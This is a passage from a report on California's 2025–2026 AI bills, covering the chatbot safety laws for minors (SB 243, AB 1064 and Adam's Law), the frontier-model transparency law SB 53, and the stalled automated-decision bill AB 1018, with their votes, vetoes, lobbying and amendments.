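Both bills passed easily. The table's vote counts come from the Legislature's analyses, and its dates come from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064 Third Reading* (2025) and three bill trackers: LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), BillTrack50's *CA AB1064* (2025) and FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025).

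| Step | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First house | Senate, 28–5 | Assembly, 59–12 (June 2) |
| Second house | Assembly, 59–1 (September 10) | Senate, 31–6 (September 10) |
| Final vote on the amended bill | Senate, 33–3 (September 11) | Assembly, 60–8 (September 11) |
| Governor | Signed (October 13) | Vetoed (October 13) |

Three Assembly members who had voted no on AB 1064 in June voted yes on the narrower version in September.

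Governor Newsom's office announced on October 13 that he had signed SB 243 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), and he vetoed AB 1064 the same day (California State Assembly, *Assembly Daily Summary*, 2025). In his veto message, Newsom called the interactions that AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent" and said he strongly supported its goal. But he wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to "a total ban" for minors, who he said need to learn how to use AI safely. He pointed to SB 243 as a framework and promised to work with the Legislature on a new bill in 2026.

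Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, noted that this echoed the trade groups' criticism. Newsom adopted their argument about breadth but did not mention free speech, lawsuits or lost tax revenue. He may have found the argument convincing on its merits, and his message doesn't show whether lobbying persuaded him. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The American Innovators Network (2025) praised the veto and called the bill well-intentioned but ambiguous.

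The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, and AB 1064 had passed both houses by more than that. The Assembly instead struck the bill from its agenda on January 22, 2026.

SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla). *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) gives July 1, 2027, but under the statute, that date applies only to operators' annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The "first-in-the-nation" label is debatable because New York had enacted a similar law on AI companions in May 2025.

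### Did $1 million in late lobbying stop AB 1064?

AB 1064 passed on September 11 and reached Newsom, who vetoed it. At a Sacramento conference in February 2026, Bauer-Kahan said that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session, and added, incorrectly, "so it didn't make it to the governor's desk".

The Daily Journal, which reported the remark, wrote that the numbers were hard to verify "with much specificity" but that "a quick review suggests she has a point". It cited the jump in Meta's and Google's spending in late 2025 and their lobbying on AB 1064, but did not confirm the $1 million, the new hires or the timing.

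Her account had also grown. When she complained to Lima-Strong in September 2025, she spoke of a single "entity" and gave no amount. Five months later, she spoke of several companies.

The underlying complaint is plausible and partly checkable. Lobbying firms' registrations from early September 2025 would show whether Meta, Google or another company had hired additional firms, and the firms' third-quarter reports would show what those clients paid. Even if the filings supported her, the late hiring didn't stop the bill in the Legislature, so it could have affected the outcome only through the governor's office.

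### From the veto to Adam's Law

The fight moved briefly to ballot initiatives. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had each proposed one on children and chatbots. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that they had merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages, prevent emotional dependency and simulated romance, and give parents more control. The partnership surprised observers because OpenAI had fought AB 1064 only months earlier.

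Other child safety and civil society groups objected to a company helping write its own rules. Children Now, an advocacy group, said the initiative "contained numerous loopholes". Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the initiative, and its framework became the starting point for new bills in the Legislature.

Padilla introduced one of them, SB 1119, in February. Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks carried a parallel bill, AB 2023, and later joined Padilla in authoring SB 1119. The Senate passed it 39–0 in May. By July, many of the 2025 opponents had come out against it too. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended, and TechNet objected in particular to the return of outside audits. The American Innovators Network said audits and yearly risk assessments would cost startups too much.

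SB 1119's authors made their last changes on Friday, August 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids AI Chatbot Safety* cited a Politico report that the changes narrowed when families could sue. It also said that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to reach Newsom, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week. Whether Altman influenced the amendments is unknown. OpenAI's letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), endorsed the bill the same day.

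The Assembly passed SB 1119 by 64–4 on August 31. Newsom signed it on September 10, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The bill's authors named it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

The new law restores much of what the 2025 amendments and veto had removed. Operators must submit to independent audits and send the findings to the attorney general, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Not knowing that a user is a minor no longer excuses an operator. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

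Adam's Law also covers many of the harms on AB 1064's list, including encouragement of self-harm, sexually explicit material and excessive flattery. AB 1064 would have kept a chatbot away from minors if it was foreseeably capable of such behavior. Adam's Law instead lets a company offer the chatbot to minors but makes the company liable if it fails to take reasonable measures to prevent the harmful output.

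## Who fought over SB 53 and AB 1018, and what happened to them?

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. AB 1018 had stalled on the Senate floor about two weeks earlier. It returned in August 2026 in a much weaker form and died without a vote. Most of SB 53's opponents were technology groups, but hospitals, banks, insurers and public agencies joined them in opposing AB 1018.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

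SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt to regulate large AI models. His first, SB 1047, would have covered the training and release of models that cost more than $100 million to build. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols before training began, including a way to shut the model down completely, and to hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

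When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's June 2025 report called for more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener based SB 53 on those ideas.

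SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of them must:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally

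A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. One example is a model that gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. They cannot retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

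The bill sets no safety standard of its own. A large developer could write a weak framework and comply with it, but it risks a fine if it publishes a strong one and breaks it.

### What Wiener cut in 2025

Committee staff wrote that amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the main provisions.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, earlier in 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
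| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | No revenue test | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | 30% of the cost of the computing used in training, for repeat offenses | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who could change which developers the law covers | A new state board | The attorney general | Only the Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

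Other amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside auditors and people hired to probe a model for flaws are not covered. Most reportable incidents must now involve actual harm. The bill also bars cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models.

Dropping the audits moved SB 53 away from the report it was meant to carry out, since the working group had stressed independent evaluation.

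### Anthropic and the trade associations

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project, and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Supporters included unions, Common Sense Media, the University of California, and AI safety organizations such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute.

Anthropic was the only major AI developer to register a position on SB 53. It endorsed the bill in the second week of September, days after the last amendments. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which gives positions as of September 9, doesn't include the company, but the Assembly committee's September 11 list does.

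Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. The company told lawmakers in a letter that it already published a safety framework and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. It argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. The bill therefore required little that Anthropic was not already doing, and made it harder for rivals to do less.

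KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* called the endorsement a big win for Wiener that might help persuade Newsom.

Among the trade associations, the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed SB 53 outright. TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless Wiener amended it further.

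OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz are on neither house's list of registered positions. Their absence doesn't show that they were neutral, because a company can lobby without registering a position and can leave public opposition to its trade associations. Google's $10,000 behested payment at Wiener's request doesn't show where the company stood on SB 53.

No published account appears to name the companies that listed SB 53 or AB 1018 in their 2025 lobbying filings. CCIA discusses both bills in its session review, *California's Legislative Push for Tech Regulation* (2025), and says the session required lobbying, so its own filings probably list them.

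### The arguments over SB 53

In a joint letter after the September 5 amendments, TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the changes but said that SB 53 still regulated developers by size rather than by risk. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. The working group had also cautioned in its report against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics.

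The Chamber of Progress complained instead that the paperwork would burden startups. The two objections are hard to satisfy together because a lower revenue threshold would have covered more potentially dangerous models but also put the full set of duties on more small companies. In the letter quoted by Senate staff, the Chamber of Progress also attacked a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was no longer in the bill.

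The joint letter's other objections were more practical. The groups feared that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the risk summaries sent to the state. They called a $1 million penalty too much for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to fix violations before any penalty. They also wanted the bill to say that a developer isn't responsible for a model that someone else has substantially modified. Lawmakers had already made most of the larger changes the industry wanted, and they passed the bill without adding these.

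The Secure AI Project and its allies replied that the duties were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily and would not burden smaller companies.

### Votes and signature on SB 53

The Senate passed SB 53 37–0 on May 28, before the working group finished its report and before the Assembly added the disclosure duties. According to FastDemocracy, the Assembly passed the expanded bill 59–7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day. Senate staff printed an Assembly count of 45–7 before the full roll call was available.

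Newsom received the bill on September 23 and signed it six days later. Most of it took effect on January 1, 2026.

### What AB 1018 would have required

AB 1018 covered ordinary software far more than frontier models. It applied to automated decision systems used in "consequential decisions", such as whether to hire someone or grant a loan. The September 2025 version set different duties for developers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 1018*, 2025).

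Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. The software company would have had to assess the tool before selling it and every year afterward, checking, among other things, whether it disadvantaged applicants of a particular race. It would also have had to give the chain information about the tool, and it could not have advertised abilities that its latest assessment didn't support.

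The supermarket chain would have had to inform applicants about the tool before and after the decision. A rejected applicant could have corrected a mistake in the personal information the tool used, such as a wrong employment date, and appealed the decision. The attorney general and some other public agencies could have sued either company for up to $25,000 per violation.

Amendments on September 5 had already narrowed the bill. They exempted generative AI systems, shortened how long companies had to keep records, and gave courts a list of factors to weigh when setting penalties.

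### Who supported and opposed AB 1018

Service Employees International Union (SEIU) California and TechEquity Action sponsored the bill. More than 50 other organizations supported it, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area, Equal Rights Advocates, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen.

The list of opponents has more than 80 names. By a rough count, only about a fifth are technology or telecommunications groups, and about as many are banks, lenders and insurers. The California Hospital Association, the California Medical Association, staffing agencies, retailers and about a dozen local chambers of commerce also opposed the bill. So did Los Angeles County and the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts.

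No large AI developer is on the list under its own name. The individual companies listed include Kaiser Permanente, Sutter Health, Delta Dental and the payments company Fiserv. Positions on the two bills compare as follows.

| Group | SB 53 | AB 1018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Support | Not listed |
| OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Not listed | Not listed |
| American Innovators Network | Not listed | Oppose |
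| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose |
| TechNet, CCIA, California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose unless amended | Oppose |
| University of California | Support | Oppose |
| SEIU California, TechEquity Action, Common Sense Media | Support | Support |

### Cost, discrimination and the right to appeal

AB 1018 drew such broad opposition because it would have regulated users of software as well as its makers, and those users included the government. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned that local agencies, the courts and state agencies might each face costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By comparison, the state Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year under SB 53.

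The University of California's health system estimated that it would pay $42 million at first and about $24 million a year after that. The Judicial Council warned that courts might lose every tool they use to assess defendants before trial, because the nonprofits, universities and other states that build them would have little reason to meet California's rules.

Other estimates depended on reading the bill very broadly. The State Water Board thought it might cover Excel workbooks. The prison system expected no immediate costs because it said it used no automated decision systems, but then listed several risk assessment tools that might count. CCIA complained that such contradictory answers left the true cost unknown. The committee made its estimates before the September 5 amendments. Two of the bodies behind the largest figures, the University of California and the Judicial Council, opposed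 the bill. The costs were probably real but smaller than the totals suggest.

Supporters argued that the lack of rules was already harming people. In their letter to lawmakers, they cited lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances, and health care software that underestimated how much care Black patients needed. They wanted developers to test systems for such bias before anyone used them, and people to be told when software had helped decide their case.

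A coalition of financial groups answered that federal law already requires lenders to explain a denial and let consumers dispute it. Their stronger objection was to appeals. Mortgage lenders rely on automated underwriting, and the groups said reviewing appeals would require a kind of manual underwriting the industry had not regularly used in nearly three decades. They did not address the evidence of racial bias in the passage Senate staff quoted.

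### How AB 1018 stalled in 2025

The Assembly passed AB 1018 50–16 on June 2, 2025. The bill then cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee 11–2 in July and the Senate Appropriations Committee 5–2 in August, leaving only a Senate floor vote and a final Assembly vote on the amendments.

On Friday, September 12, Bauer-Kahan announced that she would hold AB 1018 until 2026. CalMatters reported that the delay would give her more time to talk with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. The Senate moved the bill to its inactive file, a list of bills set aside from floor votes, and it became a two-year bill.

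Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the technology industry's concerns "helped scuttle" AB 1018, and Miller's *Tech industry successfully blocks ambitious California AI bill* (2025) drew a similar conclusion. Technology groups did fight the bill, but the list of opponents makes it doubtful that they stopped it alone. Since the Senate never voted, it is also unclear whether Bauer-Kahan lacked the votes or feared a veto.

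A veto was a real possibility. SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of automated decision systems, passed that same week, and Newsom vetoed it because he considered its restrictions too broad.

### The bill's return and death in 2026

Bauer-Kahan revived AB 1018 in August 2026 after removing much of it. The Orange County Business Council, one of the bill's opponents, described the changes in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026). The new version dropped the developers' impact assessments and outside audits, along with several uses in education. It also made special allowances for some health care businesses covered by federal privacy law.

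Deployers now generally had duties after a decision only when it produced an "adverse outcome", such as a denial or much worse terms. In the hiring example, the software company would mainly have had to supply instructions and technical information. The supermarket chain would have had to offer an explanation and an appeal only to the applicants it rejected. The new text, in CalMatters' *AB 1018*, also expressly excluded spreadsheets, which addressed the State Water Board's complaint.

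OCBC called the changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed AB 1018, arguing that it would add another layer of state rules and expose businesses to lawsuits. By then, the bill no longer included the testing requirement that supporters had considered central.

The Senate amended the bill again on August 28 and made it eligible for a floor vote on August 30, one day before the session ended, but never held the vote. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the bill as dead. Because the two-year session is over, Bauer-Kahan or another legislator would have to introduce a new one.

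Newsom did sign a narrower measure, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", according to *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that the act forbids employers to discipline or fire a worker solely on the basis of an automated system. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the result, and the worker must receive a notice.

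SB 947's limits on discipline and firing would not help the rejected supermarket applicant or someone denied an apartment or a loan. But state civil rights regulations that took effect in October 2025 give job applicants some protection by prohibiting employers from using automated systems that discriminate.
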